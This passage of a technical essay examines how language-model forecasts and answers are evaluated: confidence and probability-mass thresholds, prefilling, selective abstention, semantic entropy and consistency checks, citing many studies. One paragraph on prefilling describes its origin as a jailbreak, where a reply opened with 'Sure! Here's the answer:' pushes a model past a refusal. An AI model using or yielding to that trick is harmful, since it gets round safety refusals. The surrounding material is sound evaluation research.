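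An evaluator can remove the chance gain by fixing the threshold before the questions resolve, or by choosing it on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. In the second case, the threshold may be a poor one that did best on the first set by luck, but its score on the new questions is still an unbiased estimate of its performance. The chance gain returns if the evaluator fixes ten thresholds in advance and reports only the best, or tries another threshold on the second set whenever the score disappoints.

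Setting the threshold in advance does not fix the other problems. If the evaluator in the example had fixed the filter a year earlier, the model would still score 0.14 on the kept questions and 0.28 on the removed ones. It would still appear to outperform the crowd, even though the crowd scores better on both sets. Its skill would still be 0.32 or 0.125, depending on the reference.

The effect of a confidence threshold also depends on the questions. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue point out that all statistical evaluation of forecasts relies on a link between average past performance and expected future performance, which breaks when conditions such as the climate shift. A threshold that kept 70% of last year's questions might keep 40% of next year's, or it might keep the same share but a harder mix. Neither change could be predicted from the filtered score on last year's questions.

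## Experiments on probability mass as a test of reliability

Low option mass can mean that a model doesn't know the answer or is about to refuse. It can also mean that the model is about to give a permitted answer in other words, or that the evaluator read the probabilities at the wrong point in the reply. Most of the low mass in the experiments so far came from faulty readings, which a change to the prompt could often fix. Even when the permitted answers had almost no probability, the ratio between them was sometimes still informative. Low mass is therefore a good reason to inspect a case before deciding whether to exclude it.

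### Probability lost to synonyms

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a model can put low mass on the listed answers even when it knows the right one, because it divides its probability among strings that mean the same thing. In the paper's example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". The model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which is correct but isn't on the list. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so a worse option with a more common wording, such as "puddle", can get a higher probability.

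Their remedy divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:", so that an option is no longer ranked lower just because its wording is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on ARC Easy, another science test, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

To test whether competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a dataset of causes and effects. The model scored the same sentence after each of two options, rather than each option after the sentence, so the options no longer competed with their synonyms for probability. All the scoring methods that used the question then gave identical results. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their remedy now divides both scores by the same number and can't change which is higher. It is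 more telling that plain probabilities did better on the reversed questions than on the originals for only four of the eight model sizes.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that the probability a model places outside the answer choices can't change which choice ranks first if it is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if the top choice has a probability of 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35, 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, the runner-up would reach only 0.45.

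A probability forecast is more fragile than a choice. Let m be the option mass of "yes" and "no" together, and p the probability of "yes" after renormalisation. The missing probability could all belong to other ways of saying "yes", or all to other ways of saying "no", so the model's full probability of "yes" lies somewhere in the range

$$mp \;\le\; P(\text{yes}) \;\le\; mp + (1-m)$$

A renormalised forecast of 70% could represent a probability anywhere from 63% to 73% if the option mass is 0.9, from 35% to 85% if it is 0.5, and from 7% to 97% if it is 0.1. The ends of these ranges are the worst cases. If the missing probability splits between "yes" and "no" in the same ratio as the visible probability, 70% is exactly right.

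Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested whether models are more accurate when they put more probability mass on the answer options. They gave six models multiple-choice questions in three prompt formats, with up to eight worked examples. Lettered options and a single worked example brought the mass close to 100% for every model, but accuracy didn't always rise. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the rank correlation between mass and accuracy was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, and −0.84 for curie, an early GPT-3 model without that training.

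They also showed the models the MMLU options without the question. The models gave the options 67% of their probability on average, but their accuracy was about 30%, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding the question raised the mass by about 3 points and accuracy by about 12. High option mass therefore mostly shows that a model has identified the kind of answer expected, which it can do without being able to pick the correct one.

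### A model that answers the wrong question

Guo and colleagues found a reading fault in a forecasting task. A model writes a note of at most 32 words about a passage from an English exam. The same model then plays a reader who sees only the note and answers a multiple-choice question about the passage. It also forecasts whether that reader will be right. The forecasting prompt contains the note and the whole question, including its closing line, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." The request for a forecast comes after that line. The model must say how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

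The prompt now contains two instructions, and the models often follow them in order. In one example, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line. The 50 is a forecast, but the evaluation software reads only the first token, where "A" had nearly all the probability. In a test of 120 such prompts, the most likely first token was an answer letter on 118 and never a permitted forecast. The median option mass was about 10⁻¹⁵. A letter was also the most likely first token on 58 of the 60 prompts whose note was about an unrelated passage, so the model wasn't just copying an answer from the note.

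To compute option mass, Guo and colleagues attach each permitted reply to the full prompt, split the result into tokens, and take the first token that belongs to the reply. If T is the set of these first tokens, the option mass is

$$\mu = \sum_{t \in T} p(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

The total probability of the tokens that can begin a permitted reply, μ, counts each token once, even if several replies share it. In one test, counting duplicates gave a total of nearly 5, although a probability cannot exceed 1. For Qwen3, the first token of "10" is "1", which could also begin "12", a reply that isn't permitted, so μ is an upper limit on the probability of the permitted replies. When μ is below the floor of 0.5, the model is more likely to begin with something else than with the start of a permitted reply. The floor is used to diagnose prompts, not to discard individual forecasts.

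All nine models that Guo and colleagues tested on this prompt had medians below the floor, eight of them below 0.004. To find the cause, they deleted the question's closing line. For the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the deletion cut the share of the 64 prompts on which an answer letter was the most likely first token from at least 95% to zero. Mistral and Falcon had a different fault. Their prompt formats end without a space, so the most likely next token was often a space or a line break.

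The fix was to start the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about ", so that a number would naturally come next. This technique, called prefilling, raised the median option mass above 0.5 on all nine models and above 0.999 on the Qwen3 models.

Guo and colleagues then used 240 passages to check whether the forecasts had improved. One of their measures was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). If each passage where the reader was right is paired with each passage where the reader was wrong, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the forecast was higher for the passage where the reader was right, with ties counting as half. Random forecasts score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged but could make the Brier score much worse.

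| Average over three Qwen3 models | Original prompt | With prefilled text |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.4929 | 0.6152 |
| Brier score | 0.4749 | 0.2544 |
| Skill against a constant 0.5 | −0.90 | −0.02 |
| Skill against a constant at the readers' success rate | −1.21 | −0.18 |

With the original prompt, the forecasts ranked the passages no better than chance. Their Brier score was far worse than that of a constant forecast of 0.5, because the permitted reply with the most probability was usually 10, while the readers were correct about 69% of the time. Prefilling removed most of this error and improved the AUC (95% interval for the gain: 0.045 to 0.199), although the interval for the 14-billion-parameter model alone includes zero. With prefilling, the forecasts ranked passages slightly better than chance, but their probabilities were still less accurate than a constant 0.5.

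Excluding readings with probability mass below 0.5 would have helped little. With the original prompt, this filter would have removed all 240 passages on each of the three models, leaving nothing to score. It would have removed almost nothing with the prefilled text (2 of 192 readings in the smaller test with 64 prompts), and the remaining forecasts would still have had negative skill.

### Low mass with a good ranking

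Guo and colleagues found a case where readings with low probability mass were still informative, and excluding them would have lost a great deal of information. The case involves P(True), a method in lm-polygraph, a software library for measuring how uncertain language models are. The method prompts a model to judge whether its own answer to a question is (A) True or (B) False, then measures the probability of the word "True" at the start of the reply.

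On 500 quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset, the three Qwen3 models nearly always began their responses with a label, "(A" or "(B", instead of the word "True" or "False". The median combined probability mass on those two words was at most 0.00000005 for each model. The table shows how well three readings ranked the models' correct answers above their wrong ones, averaged over the three models.

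| Reading | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" (the library's default) | 0.473 | 0.503 |
| "True" as a share of "True" and "False" | 0.860 | 0.660 |
| Label A as a share of both labels, after prefilled text | 0.868 | 0.632 |

The default reading did no better than chance on either dataset. But the renormalised share of "True", computed from the same tiny probabilities, reached 0.860 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.815 for the best of the library's fourteen default methods that use a single answer. A filter at 0.5 would have removed all these cases, and so discarded one of the best available signals of whether an answer was correct.

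The default fails because it mixes two quantities. If M is the combined mass of "True" and "False", and R is the share of M that goes to "True", then

$$\log P(\text{True}) = \log M + \log R$$

On MMLU, R alone ranked Qwen3-4B's correct answers with an AUROC of 0.674. M alone scored 0.353, worse than chance, because correct answers tended to come with less mass. A likely reason is that the prompt quotes a lettered question, so when the model could answer it, more probability went to the answer's letter and less to "True" and "False". On Meta's Llama-3-8B, correct answers tended to come with more mass, and M scored 0.617. Keeping only the cases with the most mass would therefore have favoured wrong answers on Qwen3-4B and correct answers on Llama-3-8B.

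Low mass also had little effect on the model's answers in a simpler test. When Guo and colleagues wrote the reader's four options with a leading space, the letters' median mass fell from almost 1 to around 10⁻¹¹ or less, but the model picked the same option on 96% of 240 prompts. Its accuracy was 70% with the space and 72% without it.

Renormalising tiny probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.860 in the quiz and 0.4929 in the reading forecasts. The option mass was far below the floor in both cases, so an evaluator couldn't have used it to decide which ratio to trust and would have had to compare the ratios with known outcomes.

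### High mass with no information

High mass can be just as misleading. G-Eval, a published prompt for rating summaries from 1 to 5, ends with "Coherence:" and no trailing space. On Qwen3-4B, the five ratings had a total mass of about 0.00001. Putting a space before each rating raised the mass to 0.994, but that was only the probability of a space. Qwen3's vocabulary treats the space as a separate token, so all five options began with the same token. On each of the seven models tested, the first-token scores were identical for all five ratings.

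The first token can also match an answer option by accident. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". An evaluator who reads only the first token records a confident "A". Option mass can reveal a reply that starts with an irrelevant word, but not this mistake, because "A" counts towards the mass.

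Studies that compared first tokens with complete replies found that the two often disagreed. *My Answer is C* (2024) concludes that first-token scores heavily misrepresent what instruction-trained models go on to write, especially on sensitive topics where a refusal is likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the prompt changed. The two were similarly robust only where they matched, which happened with just one model in its experiments, Mistral. When a model is about to refuse a forecasting question, the low probability mass on the answer options reflects that refusal, and renormalising would produce a forecast that the model was not going to give.

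### The thresholds that studies use

Two studies from October 2026 exclude cases by option mass. Ansari's *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked 18 lines of open models for a random number between 1 and N and computed the probability of every permitted number. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) had seven models choose how much to take from a shared resource or give to a common fund, and measured how much probability moved to a number that the prompt had already filled in. The two studies' thresholds are hard to compare with each other or with Guo and colleagues' floor, because each study counts a different kind of mass.

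| Study | What counts as mass | Threshold | Reason | Cases below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | First tokens of the permitted replies | 0.5, for the median | Most probability lies elsewhere | Reported, then repaired |
| Ansari | Complete numbers, after which the model stops | 0.0001 | Rounding error could dominate | Removed and described in groups |
| Ansari | The same | 0.10 | The result would describe a small minority of replies | Removed; listed with results at N = 30 |
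| Montero-Porras and colleagues | Permitted answers among the five likeliest tokens | 0.90 | Too much of the distribution is invisible | Removed, with no estimate put in their place |

Ansari's lower threshold removed 1,247 of 12,325 rows, about 10%. Machine faults caused some of these removals. For example, a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters returned no valid probabilities on one computer but gave the permitted numbers a mass of 0.776 on another. Mistral-7B-Instruct failed for a different reason. In one test, it gave the digit "3" a probability of 0.797, which would easily have passed a check based on first tokens, but it almost never stopped after the number, so its complete answers had a mass below 0.00005.

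A rescaled distribution can still be informative when the probability mass is below 0.0001, the threshold under which Ansari considers it numerically meaningless. In the TriviaQA experiment, Qwen3-4B's median mass was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the renormalised share of "True" still distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.859.

There is a better argument for the threshold of 0.10, because a model's behaviour on 3% of occasions shouldn't stand for its usual behaviour. This threshold also changed a headline result, which was the choice of most even model. Ansari measures how far each distribution is from uniform, with 0 for an even spread. Mistral-7B, before instruction training, scored 0.061 for numbers from 1 to 30 and would have ranked as the most even model, but it put only 2.7% of its probability on permitted numbers. With Mistral excluded, the most even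 model is OLMo-2-7B, which scored 0.063 and put 99.5% of its probability on permitted numbers. Readers can check the effect of the exclusion because Ansari fixed both thresholds before the analysis and lists the three results that the stricter one removed at this range.

It is harder to see what was lost in the study by Montero-Porras and colleagues. One results table marks missing entries with a dash, which can mean either low probability mass or a failed request to the model's provider. Another table gives each model's average response to numbers that conflicted with its usual choice in the resource game. GPT-5.4 nano's average covers only two of the five numbers, while the other models' averages mostly cover all five.

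A threshold can penalise models that spread their probability over many answers if it counts only some of those answers. Ansari's threshold avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the permitted numbers, and OLMo-2-7B passed with an almost even spread over 30 of them. The collective-action study's threshold does penalise such models, because their providers returned only the five most likely tokens, while the main version of each game allowed 31 choices. If each number is a single token, a model that splits its probability equally between six numbers shows a mass of 5/6, or 0.83, and fails. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 31 shows 0.16. In a simpler version of the games with three choices, an even spread passes.

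Montero-Porras and colleagues acknowledge that models with spread-out probabilities may fall below the threshold, and call the rule conservative. But the rule could exaggerate the effect of the pre-filled number, which is their main question. A case passes if the pre-filled number attracts nearly all of a model's probability, but is likely to be excluded if the probability is spread over many numbers, even though that spread is evidence that the pre-filled number had little influence. Excluding these cases may also have been unnecessary. When each number is a single token, the provider either returns the pre-filled number's probability or leaves the number out of the top five, in which case its probability can't exceed one sixth. The study could have reported a range of zero to one sixth for those cases.

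The same rule would distort a test of forecasts in whole percentages, because the mass filter would select for confidence. A model that spreads its probability across ten nearby figures would fail, while one that puts all its probability on a single wrong figure would pass.

Guo and colleagues set a floor on the total probability of all permitted replies. A model can fall below it by spreading probability onto other tokens, even when its most likely first token begins a permitted reply. With a reworded prompt, the most likely first token from SmolLM2, a small open model, began a permitted forecast on 56 of 64 prompts, but the total probability of permitted replies was below 0.5 on all 64.

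Another option is to fill in the missing probabilities. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which uses models to simulate survey answers, reads the 20 most likely tokens and gives any missing option a capped share of the leftover probability. If no permitted option has a usable probability, it assigns them all equal probability, which for a yes-or-no question means a forecast of 0.5. Filling in values keeps every case in the score, but it can create results that don't come from the model. In Ansari's study, it would have made every failed reading look like a perfectly random choice.

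### Repairing the reading or deleting the case

Prefilling, or starting a model's reply for it, usually raises measured accuracy. Cappelletti and colleagues began the replies of eight models with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" on fourteen multiple-choice tests. Average accuracy rose for every model, by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points. The largest gain was for Gemma-2-9B, whose MMLU accuracy went from 33.9% to 72.1%. The lower score was mostly due to misreading the model's answers, and excluding the affected questions would have hidden how much the model knew. But on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, prefilling lowered the accuracy of an older model, Gemma-7B, from 77.5% to 64.3%.

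The choice of repair also matters. Guo and colleagues compared several on the 240 passages, using the three Qwen3 models and Llama-3-8B.

| Reading | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.500 | 0.422 |
| Prefilled text | 0.613 | 0.254 |
| Question's closing line deleted | 0.564 | 0.264 |
| Number in the model's written reply | 0.536 | 0.245 |

Deleting the closing line raised the Qwen3 models' median option mass above 0.9998, about as high as prefilling did, but the forecasts ranked the passages less well than those from prefilling. An evaluator could not have told from option mass alone that prefilling was the better repair. Reading the number from the written reply gave the lowest Brier score, though its lead over prefilling was within the margin of error. Those forecasts were nearly constant; Qwen3-14B, for instance, wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages. Llama-3-8B wrote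 no permitted number on 124 passages, and Guo and colleagues gave each of those a fallback forecast of 0.5.

An evaluator could try several of the many possible repairs and report the best, which would tend to raise the reported score by chance, just as trying several filters would. Guo and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because two shorter openings, "Number:" and "Forecast:", produced AUCs within 0.01 of the original wording's, averaged over the Qwen3 models.

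A more serious objection is that prefilling changes the system being tested. If a company deploys a model without prefilled text, its users won't get the repaired forecasts. Prefilling can also override a refusal. Cappelletti and colleagues adapted it from an attack on safety training, in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" leads a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A forecast obtained this way may reflect information the model has learned, but it hides that the model would have declined to answer.

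For a test of what a model knows, fixing how its probabilities are read is usually better than deleting the case, because the new forecasts can be scored on the same questions as every rival's. The written reply shows whether a fix is appropriate. A reply of "A" followed by "50" needs a better method of reading the probabilities, while a refusal should count as a declined question. Even with the prefilled text, 7 of Mistral's 64 prompts stayed below the 0.5 floor, and an evaluator would still have to decide whether to score them as they are, use a fallback forecast, or leave them out and report the coverage.

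## Experiments on filtering by confidence and consistency

A model can put nearly all its probability on the permitted answers and still be wrong, so some evaluators also filter by how confident the model is, or by whether its answers agree with each other. In most experiments, withholding low-confidence answers lowered the error rate on the rest, sometimes by more than half. But some of the gains appeared only when very few answers were kept, and one filter removed answers that were better than the ones it kept. Consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but hardly anyone has tested whether a forecaster's inconsistent answers are its worst.

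### Declining to answer as an ability

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) argue for selective prediction in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They say that a wrong scientific conclusion can do more harm than no conclusion, and that tests which demand an answer every time encourage guessing. Barnes and Barnes (2021) make a similar argument about climate prediction in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*. Only some states of the atmosphere and ocean are predictable, so a useful system needs a way to answer "I don't know" in the others. On this view, a test should measure a model's ability to recognise which questions it will get wrong.

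The idea of rejecting uncertain cases is much older than language models. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in 1970, and Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied the idea as a trade-off between risk and coverage in 2010. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) credit Chow with showing that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the probability of its most likely answer is the best signal for deciding which cases to reject.

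Selective risk is the mean loss on the answered cases. It is the error rate if the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the filtered Brier score if the loss is the squared error of a probability. Lowering the confidence threshold lets in more cases, and plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Here is an invented example with five cases, ordered by confidence.

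| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage if this is the last case kept | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 20% | 0 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 40% | 0 |
| 0.80 | No | 60% | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 0.65 | Yes | 80% | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.55 | No | 100% | 2/5 = 0.40 |

The mean of the five risks, a simple estimate of the AURC, is 0.197. It would be 0.13 if the two errors had the lowest confidence, and 0.40 on average if confidence were unrelated to correctness. A stricter threshold doesn't always reduce the error rate. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.80 excludes a correct answer and increases the error rate from 25% to 33%. Joining the points with straight lines, as Abdaljalil and colleagues do, gives an area of 0.157 for the same five cases, so AURCs from studies that calculate the area differently may not be comparable.

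### Filters based on repeated answers

Accuracy on answered questions hides how many questions a model skipped. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine a cautious model that is right on 99% of its answers but attempts only 5% of the questions, and a bolder one that attempts 80% and is right on 90% of its answers. The cautious model gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the other, but it gives right answers to only 4.95%, compared with 72%. None of these figures shows which model is better at choosing what to skip, because the bolder model might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare error rates at the same coverage. (This is a weaker condition than a matched subset, since two models that each answer half the questions may answer different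 halves.)

One of their filters uses semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues brought to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. The method asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares:

$$H = -\sum_k s_k \log s_k$$

where s_k is the share of answers in group k. Suppose the question is the capital of France. If six of ten answers amount to "Paris" and four to "Lyon", the entropy is 0.67. If all ten amount to "Paris", in any mixture of wordings, it is zero. The grouping keeps synonyms from making a model look uncertain.

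Zhang and colleagues tested this filter on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, reducing coverage from 73.9% to 48.6% cut the error rate from 22.9% to 8.5%. On PopQA, reducing the same model's coverage from 36.7% to 15.2% cut its error rate from 53.1% to 24.5%. Its most confident 15% of answers on PopQA were therefore slightly less reliable than its most confident 74% on TriviaQA.

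They also compared filters with TruthRL, a method that trains the model itself to abstain by rewarding correct answers and penalising errors. If r₀ is the original model's error rate with no abstention, the error rate at coverage c is

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - A - \frac{1-c}{c}\,D$$

Here A is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered, and D is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. A filter doesn't change the answers, so A is zero and the equation is the weighted average of kept and removed cases, rearranged. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and test, D was 59.5% for a filter on average token log-probability, 84.6% for one on semantic entropy and 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL was no better than the semantic-entropy filter at choosing what to withhold, but its average error rate was lower because its answers were better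 (A averaged 5.1%).

The semantic-entropy filter got worse in some cases when the model improved. After Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer more accurately, the filter's error rate on TriviaQA at 73.9% coverage rose from 7.1% to 9.7%, although the model answered more questions correctly overall. A small classifier that uses the model's internal states, refitted after the training, had an error rate of 6.0% at the same coverage.

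Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats consistently. If all ten answers had been "Lyon", the entropy would again be zero. Farquhar and colleagues aimed the method at arbitrary errors, which vary between attempts. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that consistent, systematic errors can escape any check based on agreement. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confidently wrong memories of past facts, rather than missing memories, were the main reason language models' forecasts disagreed with market prices. Forecasting may therefore be especially exposed to this problem, since a confidence filter would tend to keep those forecasts.

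### A filter that kept the worse answers

The results from Abdaljalil and colleagues are less favourable than their summary suggests. Their system uses a language model to break a scientific claim or question into conditions that must hold. A separate model scores how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The system's confidence is the largest gap between support and contradiction on any critical condition, and the system abstains when this gap falls below a threshold. They tested six language models on scientific claims from SciFact and biomedical questions from PubMedQA. The table shows error rates for some of these models; the column for all questions is 100% minus the accuracy.

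| Test and model | All questions | 90% coverage | 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, Mistral Large | 59.5% | 54.9% | 50.6% |
| SciFact, GPT-5.2 | 60.5% | 55.9% | 50.6% |
| PubMedQA, Flan-T5 | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

The paper concludes that abstention greatly reduces error at moderate coverage. But on PubMedQA, all six models had higher error rates at 80% and 90% coverage than on the full set of questions. With GPT-4o mini at 80% coverage, the system was wrong on 56% of the questions it kept and, by the weighted average, on only about 34% of those it dropped. This may be because one strongly supported condition is enough to make the system confident, even when the evidence for the others is weak. Stricter thresholds may have worked better, since Abdaljalil and colleagues report that abstention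 often halved the error rate.

The improvement on SciFact is also doubtful. Without the evidence check, the system fell back on a noncommittal verdict and scored 100% on SciFact, which implies that the correct label for every scored claim was "not enough information". A system that always gave that verdict would have made no errors at full coverage, while the system with the check on was still wrong half the time at 80% coverage.

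### Scoring only the most confident reasoning

Some evaluators filter by confidence because they want to measure only the cases that pass the filter. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Filtered Reasoning Score* that deployed systems often generate several attempts at a problem and act on the most confident one. They therefore grade the quality of a model's reasoning only on its most confident attempts.

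The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average grade, on a scale from 0 to 100, of a sample of a model's most confident attempts at a test. Nine open models made 16 attempts at each problem in six tests of mathematics, science and common sense. An attempt's confidence is the average probability of the least likely 10% of its tokens. GPT-4o mini graded a sample of 50 from the most confident 10% of each model's attempts at each test for faithfulness, coherence, usefulness and factual grounding.

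| Model | Accuracy, all problems | Rank | Filtered Reasoning Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 1 | 68.1 | 7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9% | 2 | 69.7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 68.2% | 3 | 88.5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.9% | 8 | 79.9 | 2 |

The filter helped some models and hurt others. Tightening it from the top half of attempts to the top tenth raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B's score from 85.7 to 88.5 but lowered Phi-4-Reasoning's from 81.5 to 69.7. Yet Phi-4-Reasoning's top tenth was the most accurate of any model's, at 79.3%. Many of its confident attempts reached the right answer and then repeated themselves, which made the remaining tokens highly predictable and inflated the confidence measure.

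Pathak and colleagues found that their score predicted whether choosing the most confident attempt gave better reasoning than choosing at random, with a correlation of 0.49 across 54 combinations of model and test. Accuracy and the unfiltered reasoning score didn't predict this. Some correlation was likely, because good reasoning in the most confident attempts raises both their score and the benefit of choosing those attempts.

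When used to compare models, the score has the same weakness as any filter based on a model's own confidence: each model's confidence determines which of its attempts count. Just over 64% of problems contributed at least one attempt to the top tenth, so more than a third may have had no influence on a model's score. However, the selection did not simply favour easy problems. Problems that the model solved in at most 4 of 16 attempts supplied 22.3% of the selected attempts, while problems it always solved supplied 16.4%. The paper also reports accuracy on all problems beside the filtered score.

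### Weather forecasts ranked by confidence

Climate scientists use confidence filters to look for "forecasts of opportunity", forecasts made when conditions are unusually predictable. Mayer and Barnes (2021), in *Subseasonal Forecasts of Opportunity Identified by an Explainable Neural Network*, trained a network to predict circulation over the North Atlantic 22 days ahead from conditions in the tropics. The network predicts whether air pressure will be above or below normal, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to the more likely outcome.

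Accuracy rose as Mayer and Barnes narrowed the sample to the most confident 50% of predictions and then the most confident 10%. They had reason to expect this because the Madden–Julian oscillation, a large pattern of tropical storms that moves slowly eastwards, affects weather further north weeks later. Its active phases should therefore make the North Atlantic more predictable. When they traced which inputs had led the network to correct predictions, they found patterns resembling this oscillation. Such evidence supports a filter better than a rise in accuracy alone, which could be luck.

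In an earlier study, *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2020), a network predicted temperatures three months ahead with an accuracy of 62% on all test cases, 63% on the most confident half and 82% on the most confident tenth. These figures imply an accuracy of about 58% for the rest of the more confident half and 61% for the less confident half. Outside the top tenth, confidence was therefore almost no guide to accuracy. The 82% is uncertain because the training and test data together contained only 63 correct predictions in that tenth.

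Barnes and Barnes tested whether networks do better if they learn to abstain during training. They used artificial sea-temperature data so that they would know which cases were predictable. In one experiment, the 29% of samples with a strong simulated El Niño all had correct labels, and half of the others had wrong ones. They compared a network that had an extra "abstain" output and a penalty for using it with an ordinary network whose least confident predictions they removed afterwards. Both were more accurate at lower coverage, but at the same coverage the network that learned to abstain was better by up to 4.5 percentage points. In a companion paper on predicting quantities, *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for regression problems* (2021), a network of this kind made predictions for about 24% of cases, close to the 29% that were predictable by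 design. Real weather records don't mark which cases are predictable, so these results show what the method can do under favourable conditions.

Forecasts of opportunity have no standard cut-off. *Deep Learning Meets Teleconnections* (2025), a study of European winter weather, uses predictions above the 90th percentile of certainty. Mayer and Barnes used the most confident 20% in a 2022 paper on how predictability may change in a warmer climate. Their paper shows maps of accuracy for all predictions next to maps for the top 20%, in a figure that Eos reproduces in *Quantifying Changes in Midlatitude Subseasonal Prediction Skill*.

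### Consistent forecasters and inconsistent answers

A consistency filter requires a measure of how much a model's forecasts contradict each other. Paleka and colleagues calculate one such measure, arbitrage, which is the profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting the contradictions. They treat each forecast as a price in a market with a logarithmic payoff. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ receives ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

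In their election example, both parties have a 60% chance. Assume that one of them must win, and that a trader moves both prices to 50%. On the winning party the trader loses ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, and on the losing party gains ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.223. The profit is 0.041 whichever party wins, about four times their threshold of 0.01. For any forecast p of an event and q of its negation, the largest profit that a trader can guarantee is

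$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

which is zero when p and q sum to one.

Paleka and colleagues compared the average violation with the Brier score for about a dozen forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. A positive correlation means more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Consistency check | Correlation, questions from forecasting platforms | Correlation, questions from news articles |
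|---|---|---|
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Event and negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |

The conditional check, which requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both, did best. The negation check is the easiest to turn into a filter, but its correlation had the wrong sign on the news questions. Part of the overall correlation also comes from stronger models doing better across tasks. The models' error rates on the MMLU exam questions correlated with their Brier scores on the same two sets of questions at 0.55 and 0.38.

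These correlations support the claim that consistent forecasters are more accurate. Filtering relies on a different claim, that a single forecaster's inconsistent answers are less accurate than its consistent ones, which a correlation across forecasters can't establish. A calculation suggests that the effect could be small. Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, and p + q differs from 1 by d. Replacing p with the average of p and 1 − q, and changing q to match, improves the mean Brier score on the two questions by exactly d²/4, whether or not the event happens. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the improvement is 0.0025. A consistency check can also miss larger errors. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event and 10% to its negation is consistent, but if the true probability is 50%, the error adds 0.16 to the expected Brier score.

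The closest experimental evidence comes from Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its negation, and tried several ways of making the answers logically consistent.

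| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in partition violations |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest adjustment that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model that reads the reasoning behind each forecast | −9.3% | −86% |

A partition violation is a set of forecasts that should sum to one but doesn't. Of the two methods that removed every contradiction, one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. Both were less accurate than averaging ten runs, which removed less than half of the inconsistency. The trained model's improvement fell to 2.7% when Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning, so most of its gain came from that extra information.

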